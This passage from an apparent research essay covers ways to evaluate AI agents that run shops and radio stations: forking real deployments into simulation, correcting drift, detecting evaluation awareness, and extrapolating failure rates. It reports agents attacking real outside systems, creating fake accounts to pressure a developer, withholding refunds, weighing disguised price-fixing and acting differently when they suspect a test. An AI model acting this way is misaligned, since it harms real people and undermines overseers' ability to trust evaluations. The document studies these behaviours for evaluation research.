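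Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, run by Gemini 3.1 Pro. By mid-May it had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot what it had already bought because old orders dropped out of its working memory. Agents in the vending simulation also lost track of their orders, so this weakness may well have carried over from the simulation to the real business.

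### Why one café can't rank two models

Around early June, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. By then the café had lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs, and the losses shrank a little over the following weeks. In a talk that summer, Petersson said GPT-5.5 seemed better at the job but warned that the two models were very hard to compare.

Gemini ran the café while newspapers were writing about it. The publicity brought in customers, which should have helped sales, but it may also have attracted people who wanted to fool the agent. Gemini also had to pay for the initial equipment and stock, while GPT-5.5 probably inherited some of the 6,000 napkins. Some of these differences favoured Gemini and others favoured GPT-5.5, so it isn't clear which model had the easier time. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café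 had fewer than ten purchases on most days and still made no profit.

A fairer design would switch between the models every two weeks in random order, so that neither got all the publicity. Each would still inherit the other's stock and notes, so the evaluator should ignore the first few days after each switch.

When staff at the café asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, it found no sales outside them and concluded that they were the best hours, although the café had never opened at any other time. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake, because the record of one deployment shows only what happened under one model and one series of decisions.

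The radio stations have a similar problem. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how Andon Labs gave four models the same instructions and $20 each, but only one station per model. In early June 2026, Gemini's station briefly had nearly 70 per cent of the listeners, and by 22 June Claude's had about 60 per cent, so a ranking based on a single day could have put either model first.

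A single deployment can still measure things that happen often within it, such as how many customers ask for a discount, but it can't show how often businesses fail. If the only shop goes bankrupt, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 5 to 100 per cent.

### Repeating one decision 25 times

Andon Labs tries to get around this by forking its real businesses and continuing the copies in simulation. The agent has real experience up to the moment of the fork, and the evaluator can repeat the simulation from there as often as the budget allows. Just before his talk, Petersson made a copy of the San Francisco store. During the talk, he started the copy and told its agents through Slack to delete everything on their computer. They refused, and the real store was unaffected.

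A more systematic test began with an incident on Gemini's radio station. A listener requested "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis. The agent played it, then apologised on air in early June after listeners explained the song's history. Andon Labs then forked the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models.

| Model | How often it played the song | Plausible true rate |
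|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% | 74–99%, if it played the song 23 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half | 31–72%, if it played the song 13 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | Up to 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Up to 11% |

The last two limits come from the same formula as the limits for simulated years without a failure. Since (1 − 0.113)<sup>25</sup> is about 5 per cent, the true rate could be as high as about 11 per cent at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a station that received such a request every week would play the song about six times a year, even though its model never did so in the test.

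Gemini played the song 13 times, while two models always refused. A split this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. In some trials, Gemini noted the song's historical baggage and the need for care, then played it anyway.

However, all 25 trials began from the same moment, so they measure how much a model's answer varies in that one situation. A different listener or week of broadcasts might produce a different rate. Running one trial from each of 25 dates would give better evidence about the station in general.

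The replay also doesn't show that a fork reproduces what really happened, because it used Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Android Authority names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the station's host in May. Running the replay with the original model would help test this. If that model refused all 25 times, something about the fork would probably be wrong, because the real station did play the song.

### Climate predictions that start from the present

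Climate scientists also start some simulations from a copy of the real state. Most projections for 2100 don't need this, because the exact starting conditions stop mattering long before then. Predictions for the next few years do, because an unusually warm patch of ocean can persist that long. *The Decadal Climate Prediction Project (DCPP) contribution to CMIP6* (Boer et al., 2016) sets out a shared design for these predictions. Modelling centres start their models from observed conditions in each year since 1960 and run at least ten simulations from every start, each lasting five years or more.

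These predictions drift. Suppose that when a model runs freely, its North Atlantic settles at a temperature 1°C colder than the real one. If modellers start it from the real temperature, it will gradually cool towards that colder temperature, even if nothing in the real ocean is changing. The size of the error depends on the lead time, which is the time since the start. *Initialized Earth System prediction from subseasonal to decadal timescales* (Meehl et al., 2021) treats drift as a general problem for forecasts from weeks to a decade ahead.

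Forecasters estimate the drift from hindcasts. For each lead time τ, they average the errors over all the start dates:

drift(τ) = average of (predicted value − observed value) at lead time τ

They then subtract drift(τ) from a new prediction. If predictions for the third year have been 0.4°C too cold on average, they add 0.4°C to the next third-year prediction. When they score a past prediction, they should leave its own error out of the average, because otherwise the correction would use the outcome being predicted.

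The correction removes only the average error. As the lead time grows, the simulations also spread apart and lose the information they started with, and subtracting the average error can't restore it. The correction also can't undo the effects the error had during the run. For example, if the cold ocean shifted the simulated storms, adding 0.4°C afterwards doesn't correct the storms' positions.

### How a forked shop would drift

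A forked shop has a real agent in a simulated world, so it should drift towards the habits of its simulated customers and suppliers. Suppose real customers ask for six discounts a week, while simulated customers with no real conversation to continue ask for two. Just after the fork, the simulated customers may haggle as much as the real ones because they are continuing real conversations. As those conversations end, the requests would fall towards two a week. The owner could add the missing requests to the forecast, but the simulated profit would still be too high because the agent would have spent weeks with easier customers.

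The agent's memory also fills with simulated messages. If it holds the last 1,000 messages and handles 100 a day, none of the real ones will remain after ten days, except for anything it saved in its notes. This fits Petersson's report that forks are most convincing in the first few turns, when agents are also least likely to suspect a simulation. The radio replay needed only one decision near the start, but a forecast of the next three months would depend mostly on later turns, when the fork has had time to drift.

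### Letting the real shop run alongside

An evaluator can measure this drift by keeping the real shop open after the fork. Every Monday for several months, they copy the shop, run the copy ten times for eight simulated weeks and save the results. The real shop continues with the same model, harness and staff. After eight real weeks, the evaluator compares its records with the saved results to see how far each forecast was off at every lead time.

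The evaluator should also run an ordinary simulation that starts with a new shop and no history. Climate scientists make the same comparison to find out how long starting from the observed state improves a prediction. Here is an invented example of the results for weekly profit, after the evaluator has corrected both kinds of simulation for their average errors.

| Weeks since the fork | Average error before correction | Typical error left in the fork | Typical error of the new-shop simulation |
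|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 too high | $40 | $150 |
| 2 | $60 too high | $70 | $150 |
| 4 | $140 too high | $130 | $150 |
| 8 | $190 too high | $150 | $150 |

If a fork predicts a profit of $500 in its fourth week, the corrected forecast would be $360. By the eighth week, the real history no longer improves the forecast, so the owner might as well use the cheaper simulation.

The ten runs should also vary about as much as reality does. If they do, the real result will fall outside their range about two times in 11. If it falls outside half the time, the runs vary too little. Profit shouldn't be the only measure, because drift may show up earlier in the length of customers' messages, the number of discount requests or the share of late deliveries.

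Human help can distort the comparison. If Andon Labs reminds the real agent of a forgotten policy in the third week and nobody reminds the copies, the real and simulated histories will diverge for a reason that has little to do with the simulated customers. The evaluator can either give the copies the same kind of help under a written rule, or report the results before and after the first major intervention separately.

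Forks from successive Mondays also overlap and share the same real customers, so 12 of them provide much less evidence than 12 independent tests. One unusual week would affect up to eight of them. Forking many shops would help more. According to Slashdot, Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it would open Pion, the platform behind its businesses, to other people so they could run more real-world experiments. Thirty shops with different owners would still share a season and perhaps a model, but they would give a much better estimate of drift than 30 copies of one shop.

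A correction based on a hindcast of an older agent may fail for a new one. Running the new agent in one real shop for a few weeks, alongside its own forks, would show whether the old correction still works.

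## Finding out whether the agent knows it is in a simulation

Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it or that its world is a simulation. An agent reads everything the simulator sends and may conclude that its customers don't exist. If it then treats them differently, even a simulator with realistic prices, deliveries and customers can give the wrong answer. Climate science has no method for checking for this, because the atmosphere behaves the same way whether or not anyone is modelling it.

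### How awareness can bias a result

The direction of the error depends on what the agent suspects. If it thinks its customers are simulated, it may cheat them more readily than it would cheat real people, and the simulation will overstate its misconduct. But if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, it may behave better than it would in a real shop, and the simulation will understate its misconduct.

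Both errors may have affected one set of results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to plant harmful code on people outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might have done so less often with real tools. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so, while the older Claude Mythos 5 did in 60 per cent of runs. However, the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

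An agent's awareness that it is in a simulation can also lower its score without any misconduct, as may have happened to Claude Fable 5.2 in the vending test. According to 新智元, the model thought even customers' complaints were exam questions.

### Why a long run gives more away

Every message from the simulator is another chance for the agent to notice something odd. If each message had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the simulation away, the agent would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding out in a test of 100 messages, but a 95 per cent chance in a simulated year of 3,000 messages. A long run also lets the agent compare messages, so it may notice that 50 suppliers all write in the same style, even if each email looks natural on its own.

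An agent can keep suspecting that it is in a simulation after it can no longer see the message that made it suspicious. When an agent's working memory fills up, many harnesses condense the older messages into a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary describes the customers as simulated, the agent starts the next few weeks with that belief.

An agent may suspect that it is in a simulation even if the simulator contains no mistakes. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether a certain real person was real, it cited the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation in 12 per cent of its answers, although the model came out in June 2026. In about 1 per cent, it treated the agreement between dates on different websites as a sign of a well-made simulation. A correct date can therefore make an agent suspicious in a simulation, and it could do the same in a real shop.

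### Being able to tell, saying so and acting on it

An agent may recognise a test when asked, yet never mention it while working or let it affect a decision. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2's conversations from real use, simulated deployment and traditional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 (1) classified each conversation as real use or an evaluation, and looked for reasoning about (2) a test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and (3) how the model was overseen.

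| Source of the conversations | Classed as an evaluation when asked | Mentioned an alignment test unprompted | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

On each of the traditional tests, including those for coding and mathematics, the detector classed between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conversations as evaluations. Most seemed to be identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The detector also wrongly classed 5.38 per cent of real-use conversations as evaluations, and many of these came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

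The tests for cheating show why an evaluator can't rely on an agent's own remarks. The detector recognised all of them, but the model mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2 per cent. The detector had an advantage, since it read the finished conversation and answered a direct question. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in their hacking exercises, where Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs but identified one 45 per cent of the time when they asked about the purpose afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

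The encouragingly low figures for simulated deployment don't carry over to a simulated year. Only the last reply in each conversation was simulated, so almost everything the detector read was real. In a simulated shop, the simulator writes nearly everything the agent reads.

It is harder to measure whether awareness changes what an agent does. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated audits and judged that in 43 per cent of them, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic also warns that methods that translate internal activity into words can produce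 made-up explanations.

### Unpaid refunds and insurance fraud

Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, which directly links awareness of the simulation to possible misconduct. Andon Labs thinks the model often made excuses because of this awareness. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

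However, the same model refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If believing that nobody would be hurt were enough to make it misbehave, it should have committed fraud too, because a simulated insurer can't lose real money. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect, and cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

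The invitation to commit fraud may also have looked like a test of conduct. Fable 5 might then have skipped payments because it thought the customers were simulated, and refused the fraud because it thought someone was watching. An evaluator could investigate this by keeping the invitation the same and varying how easily the insurer could discover the fraud. If Fable 5 refused equally often when the insurer couldn't find out, fear of detection would be a less likely reason for the refusals.

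### When agents take the real world for a simulation

Agents have also mistaken real environments for simulations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated while it published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

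Anthropic first said the incidents happened because the models believed their targets were part of the exercise, but later decided that the models' output alone didn't justify such strong claims. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap exists because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the working agent. But the agent had described 72 per cent of the evidence as simulated, so it hadn't just failed to raise the question.

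The agent's answers also changed over the 1,881 actions of the run. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might up to 88 per cent of the time. The rate fell to almost zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40 per cent after the second. An evaluator who questions an agent only on the first simulated day could therefore badly misjudge what it will believe in the tenth month.

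AISI had a similar incident in July 2026 while testing models with real internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI (2026) found that nobody was harmed.

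Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this case with simulated tools. They started from the compaction summary of the agent's earlier work, which misleadingly called real people "personas". They corrected this wording and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said this would harm a real person when asked directly. When they also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

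Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real had no visible effect on its actions, but forbidding the attack had a large effect. The replays began after the agent had chosen its plan, so the clarifications might have worked better if given at the start. The replays were also simulations, and an agent that realised this could have ignored the clarifications. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis for this reason.

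Anthropic's own replays had a somewhat different result. Hints that the internet was real didn't significantly change Mythos 5's actions, but one line stating outright that a computer was on the public internet always stopped it from using its original route. In 22 per cent of the replays with that line, it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the agent says its world is simulated, because agents also say this during real work. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for its internal use. This is good advice for a shop owner who wants to know whether an agent could cheat a customer. To estimate how often it would, the owner also needs to know how often the agent would suspect that real customers are simulated.

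### Comparing suspicious runs with the rest

The easiest test uses runs the evaluator already has. Suppose an agent mentions a simulation in 20 of 60 simulated years. It withholds valid refunds in eight of those 20 years (40 per cent), but in only four of the other 40 (10 per cent). The difference suggests that awareness makes the agent less honest.

But the suspicious runs may differ in other ways. A year with many strange complaints could make the agent suspicious and also leave it short of cash, so it might have withheld refunds even if it had suspected nothing. The evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing years with similar numbers of complaints. The agent may also have been suspicious in some of the other 40 runs without saying so, which would make the effect of awareness look smaller than it is.

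To find unspoken suspicion, the evaluator can copy the agent at regular intervals, question the copy and then delete it, so that the question doesn't influence the main run. But the answers depend on the wording. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked an ordinary question and 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note. Asking the same neutral question every simulated month would at least show whether the answers are changing.

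### Changing only the cues

An evaluator can separate the effect of awareness from the effect of a difficult year by running the same simulation in several versions that differ only in what the agent is told. One version might include a sentence saying that the customers are simulated, another a sentence saying that someone will grade the agent's conduct, and a third a neutral sentence of the same length.

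peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and deliberately chose the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments. The line may also have worked partly as a hint about how to behave.

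An evaluator could afford to detect a change as large as Fable 5.2's in a simulated shop. If the agent cheated in ten of 30 runs of one version and two of 30 runs of the other, *p* would be about 0.02. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a change as small as Fable 5.1's would require about 2,500 runs of each version, which would cost over $500,000 at $104 a run.

If the cue makes no difference, the evaluator still can't conclude that awareness has no effect, because the agent may have recognised the simulation in every version. A cue's effect can also fade. In its replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic added a reminder of which systems were within the exercise. The agent stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when there were three turns in between. A sentence at the start of a simulated year might have little effect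 by the summer. The evaluator could repeat it, for example at the foot of every email, but a real shop's emails wouldn't contain such a sentence.

### Building the simulation from real material

The evaluator can instead try to remove the clues that reveal the simulation. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested this with Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model invents situations to test another. They gave the inventing model real instructions, tool descriptions and code to build the situations from. In each situation, a coding agent had to fix a program that could not pass its tests, and was told not to change the tests.

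They measured realism much as OpenAI did for its simulated tools, by asking a language model judge which record in a pair was the test. Across 50 audits, using real material raised the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit for the real coding session from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent under test, cheated about as often with the real material as without it.

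This could mean that Sonnet 4.5's behaviour didn't depend on realism, or that even the improved scenes looked too much like tests. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain whether it is being tested. Their judge also measured how well another copy of Sonnet 4.5 could spot a test, not what the working agent believed.

Some situations look like tests however realistic the details are. In a scene where an agent could prevent its own shutdown, adding real material alone left the score near zero. Rewriting the scene raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding real material then raised it to 19.3 per cent. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations that contained harmful requests. A real customer who asks a shop's agent to help with fraud might arouse suspicion too, so the evaluator should aim for the same level of suspicion as in a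 real shop rather than for none.

These audits lasted at most 60 turns, so they don't show whether real material keeps a simulated year convincing. An evaluator could check by pairing each week from the simulated shop with a week from a real one and asking the judge which is simulated. If the judge can't tell in January but nearly always can by October, the later months need more real material before the evaluator relies on the agent's behaviour in them.

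## Going beyond the tested horizon and conditions

An evaluator may have good evidence about an agent's first month, including some from a real shop, and none about its twelfth. Any claim about the whole year then depends on an assumption about how the agent's failure rate changes over time. A similar problem arises under untested conditions, such as when wholesale prices double.

### From one month to a year

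Suppose an agent runs 60 simulated shops for 30 days, and 57 of them (95 per cent) finish without a breakdown. If the failure rate stays constant, 5 per cent of the remaining shops will break down in each further 30 days. A year contains about 12.2 such periods, so 0.95<sup>12.2</sup>, or about 54 per cent, of the shops would last the year.

Engineers often use a Weibull curve when the failure rate may change:

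S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

S(*t*) is the share of shops that are still sound after *t* days, *s* sets the timescale, and *k* sets the curve's shape. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls over time, as with machines whose defects show up early. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises, as with parts that wear out. When 95 per cent of shops are still sound after 30 days, the formula becomes S(*t*) = 0.95<sup>(*t*/30)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>.

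| Days | Falling rate (*k* = 0.6) | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Rising rate (*k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 90 | 91% | 86% | 77% |
| 180 | 86% | 74% | 47% |
| 365 | 79% | 54% | 11% |

All three curves fit the 30-day result exactly, but they imply very different shares of shops lasting the year. The 30-day result is also uncertain. With 57 successes in 60 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 99 per cent. Even if the failure rate is constant, that range implies that between 16 and 88 per cent of shops would last the year.

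More 30-day runs could help show the shape of the curve. With a falling rate, about two thirds of the first month's breakdowns would happen in the first 15 days, compared with about a third with a rising rate. Three breakdowns are far too few to show this difference, but 1,000 runs would produce about 50. The evaluator would still have to assume that the curve keeps its shape for another 11 months.

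Longer runs are a better use of the money than many 30-day runs. After 180 days, about 52 of 60 shops would still be sound with the falling rate, 44 with the constant rate and 28 with the rising rate. These 60 runs would take about a third as much simulated time as 1,000 runs of 30 days and would test half of the year directly.

### When shops differ in difficulty

The failure rate of a group of shops can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable. Suppose 90 per cent of shops are easy, with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each month, and the other 10 per cent are hard, with a 41 per cent chance. In the first month, 5 per cent of all shops break down. By the twelfth month, nearly all the hard shops have broken down, and the monthly rate among the remaining shops is about 1 per cent.

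About 80 per cent of these shops last the year, almost the same as on the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. But that average is little use to an individual owner, because an easy shop has an 89 per cent chance of lasting the year and a hard one less than 1 per cent.

The evaluator can detect such a mixture by running every shop twice. If all shops had the same 5 per cent risk, both runs would break down in the first month in 0.25 per cent of shops. In the mixture, this would happen in about 1.7 per cent, because the hard shops are more likely to break down both times.

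### What is known about agents' failure rates

Much of the evidence comes from METR, which tests AI models, mostly on software tasks, and compares an agent's success rate with the time a skilled person needs for each task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human work fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. At a constant failure rate, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

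Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to the data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls during a task. It was usually about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. However, METR's curve fitted slightly better, and the longest task that an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time is 20 times as long on METR's curve as on the Weibull curve. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already warned that there was too little data for a confident estimate even at 95 per cent.

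Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind can't be used to tell whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, so the curve could be falling for the same reason as in the mixture of easy and hard shops. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within each task, so the agent's failure rate during a task could be falling, constant or rising.

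Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these possibilities. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to allow for differences in difficulty, the failure rate appeared to rise for all five of the most capable models in an older set of results and for nine of ten in a newer one. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence for a rising rate remained for three of the five older models and none of the ten newer ones.

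Even these results assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the start of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800. The drop was even larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have been the main cause.

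These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a shop. But a 30-day simulation may still differ from the first 30 days of a year-long one. It did in the simulated software company, where a shorter horizon also gave agents less reason to invest. The evaluator can test for this by running the same shops at both lengths and comparing how many are sound on day 30.

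Some studies follow agents step by step, which avoids the problem of comparing different tasks. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The chance of giving in stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it was highest at the start, and for Llama 3.1 8B it peaked twice, which a Weibull curve can't represent. Telling an agent in the prompt to act as a child instead of an adult made the odds of giving in at each step almost nine times higher.

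*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on artificial tasks. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. Agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so one early error could spoil many later steps. The share of correct steps would then fall even if the chance of making a first error never changed, so the drop alone does not show a rising failure rate.

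*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks but only 22.2 per cent of tasks about four times as long. A constant failure rate would give 33 per cent. Across all ten models, however, the average fell from 76.3 to 50.5 per cent, a smaller drop than a constant failure rate would produce. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part in 1 per cent of short tasks and 25 per cent of the longest ones. This again suggests that the start of a long task can be harder than a short task.

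An agent's ability to recover may matter more than how often it makes mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which an agent can make an error and then either correct it or fail before doing so. Suppose an agent that is working correctly has a 3 per cent chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance per step of causing failure. About 44 per cent of runs survive 100 steps if the agent has a 10 per cent chance of correcting the error at each step, rising to about 77 per cent if that chance is 50 per cent.

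A month-long trial may contain only a few breakdowns but dozens of smaller errors, such as a delivery recorded twice. The evaluator can measure how often the agent finds and corrects these errors, which might predict the rest of the year better than the number of breakdowns does.

No general rule for extrapolating from short runs to long ones has emerged. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict agents' reliability over them. Without such a theory, an evaluator who has only 30-day runs should report the yearly figure for several plausible values of the shape parameter. Choosing 0.6 to match METR's results would be a mistake, partly because METR measures task length in human working time rather than days of running a shop.

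### Predicting the year from the first week

Climate scientists sometimes use a quantity they can observe now to estimate one in the distant future, a method called an emergent constraint. They calculate both quantities in many climate models. If models with higher values of the observable quantity also tend to have higher values of the future one, scientists fit a line to the results. They then measure the observable quantity in the real climate and use the line to estimate the future one.

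An evaluator could do the same with 20 agents in a simulated shop. Let *x* be the percentage of orders an agent records wrongly in its first week, and *y* the money it loses to such mistakes over the year. Suppose the best-fitting line is *y* = $500 + $800*x*. If a new agent records 3 per cent of its orders wrongly in its first week at a real shop, the line predicts a loss of $2,900 over the year. Because the line comes entirely from the simulation, it will be misleading if the simulator leaves out something that causes larger losses later.

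Different emergent constraints can give conflicting answers. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) examines four published constraints on the climate's long-term sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Two of them give incompatible probability distributions, one pointing to high warming and the other to much lower warming. The estimates also depend on how confident scientists are in the physical explanation for each relation.

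In 2020, Schlund and colleagues tested 11 constraints on a new generation of climate models. Nearly all of the relations were weaker in the newer models, and the resulting estimates of warming were less precise. The newer models represented clouds differently, which probably changed the processes behind many of the relations. Some of the original relations may also have been coincidences, since researchers had found them in a small number of models.

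The claim that an agent's first week predicts its later behaviour could fail for the same reasons. A relation found among agents with small memories may disappear once developers give agents better note-taking software. An evaluator with 20 agents and hundreds of first-week measurements will also find some measurements that correlate with behaviour over the year only by chance.

Even a real relation between early behaviour and later failure may be less useful than it looks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* discusses data that researchers have used to predict failures early in a run. Almost all the comparisons behind the reported accuracy were between runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, early predictions of failure were hardly better than chance. A first-week warning might therefore show that a shop is difficult, but not whether this particular run is going badly.

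In *ReLiveGym*, early results revealed some problems but not others. A poor sleep schedule was often visible from the first days, and when the researchers ran three copies of an agent at once, they dropped weaker copies on day 2 and day 7. But the agent that later slept for three weeks would have passed any check of its first-week results.

An owner who wants to rely on an agent's first week should be able to explain why it would affect the rest of the year. If the explanation is that an agent without proper records loses track of its orders, the evaluator can make some agents keep proper records from the first day and check whether they do better in the tenth month. The relation should also hold for agents that weren't used to find it, including newer models.

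### AI climate models outside the historical record

A good hindcast doesn't show that a simulator will work in new conditions. AI climate models are a clear example because, like simulated customers, they learn much of their behaviour from past data.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these models. The models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the real sea surface temperatures. Nearly all had trained only on data up to 2014, so the last ten years tested them on new data. Most matched the average climate more closely than a conventional physical model did, but they had an advantage because their training data came from the same source as the data used to score them. Some underestimated the warming trend.

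Henn and colleagues then raised all sea surface temperatures by 2°C and by 4°C. Nobody has observed such a world, but physics and conventional models suggest that the land should warm more than the sea. At least two of the AI models produced this pattern. Two others showed no extra warming over land, and three predicted that the land would cool, which is physically implausible. One of those three, cBottle-1.3, had been among the better models at reproducing the historical warming pattern.

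How the models received the new temperatures may explain part of the disagreement. Several needed artificial sea temperatures for land areas, and some kept these at their old values while the real sea warmed. This doesn't explain all the differences, so the models' internal designs probably matter too.

A model can also learn a faulty relation that its training data doesn't reveal. Henn and colleagues didn't let the models use carbon dioxide levels because these rise steadily, so a model could infer the date from them and memorise when past El Niños happened without learning what causes them. A customer simulator could make the same mistake if a shop raised its prices every month. It might attribute a fall in sales to higher prices when the cause was the end of summer.

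*Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) says it "appears infeasible" to learn from observations alone how the climate responds to unobserved influences. The paper sets two minimum requirements for AI climate models. Users must be able to change each outside influence separately, and modellers must test the models under conditions outside their training data.

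For a simulated shop, the owner could sell the same drink at different prices in similar weeks, so that the simulator's data separates the effect of price from the effect of season. The evaluator could then double the foot traffic, stop deliveries for two weeks or raise wholesale prices by half, and run the same agent in several simulators. If the simulators agree about ordinary weeks but disagree about a two-week shortage, the owner shouldn't rely on any of them to predict how the agent would handle a shortage. Even if they agree about the shortage, the owner should also look for real shops that have been through one.

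### Whether small errors in a simulator ruin its probabilities

No simulator is exactly right, even under conditions it has been tested under. Philosophers of climate science disagree about how much a small error in a model's design can distort its predictions.

Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that a slightly wrong model can give badly wrong probabilities. Their example uses the logistic map, a simple formula for how a population, such as the fish in a pond, changes from one step to the next:

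*x*<sub>next</sub> = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the population as a fraction of its maximum possible size. Suppose the true rule also multiplies the result by 0.98 + 0.08*x*(1 − *x*). This factor is always between 0.98 and 1, and the model's error in a single step is at most 0.005.

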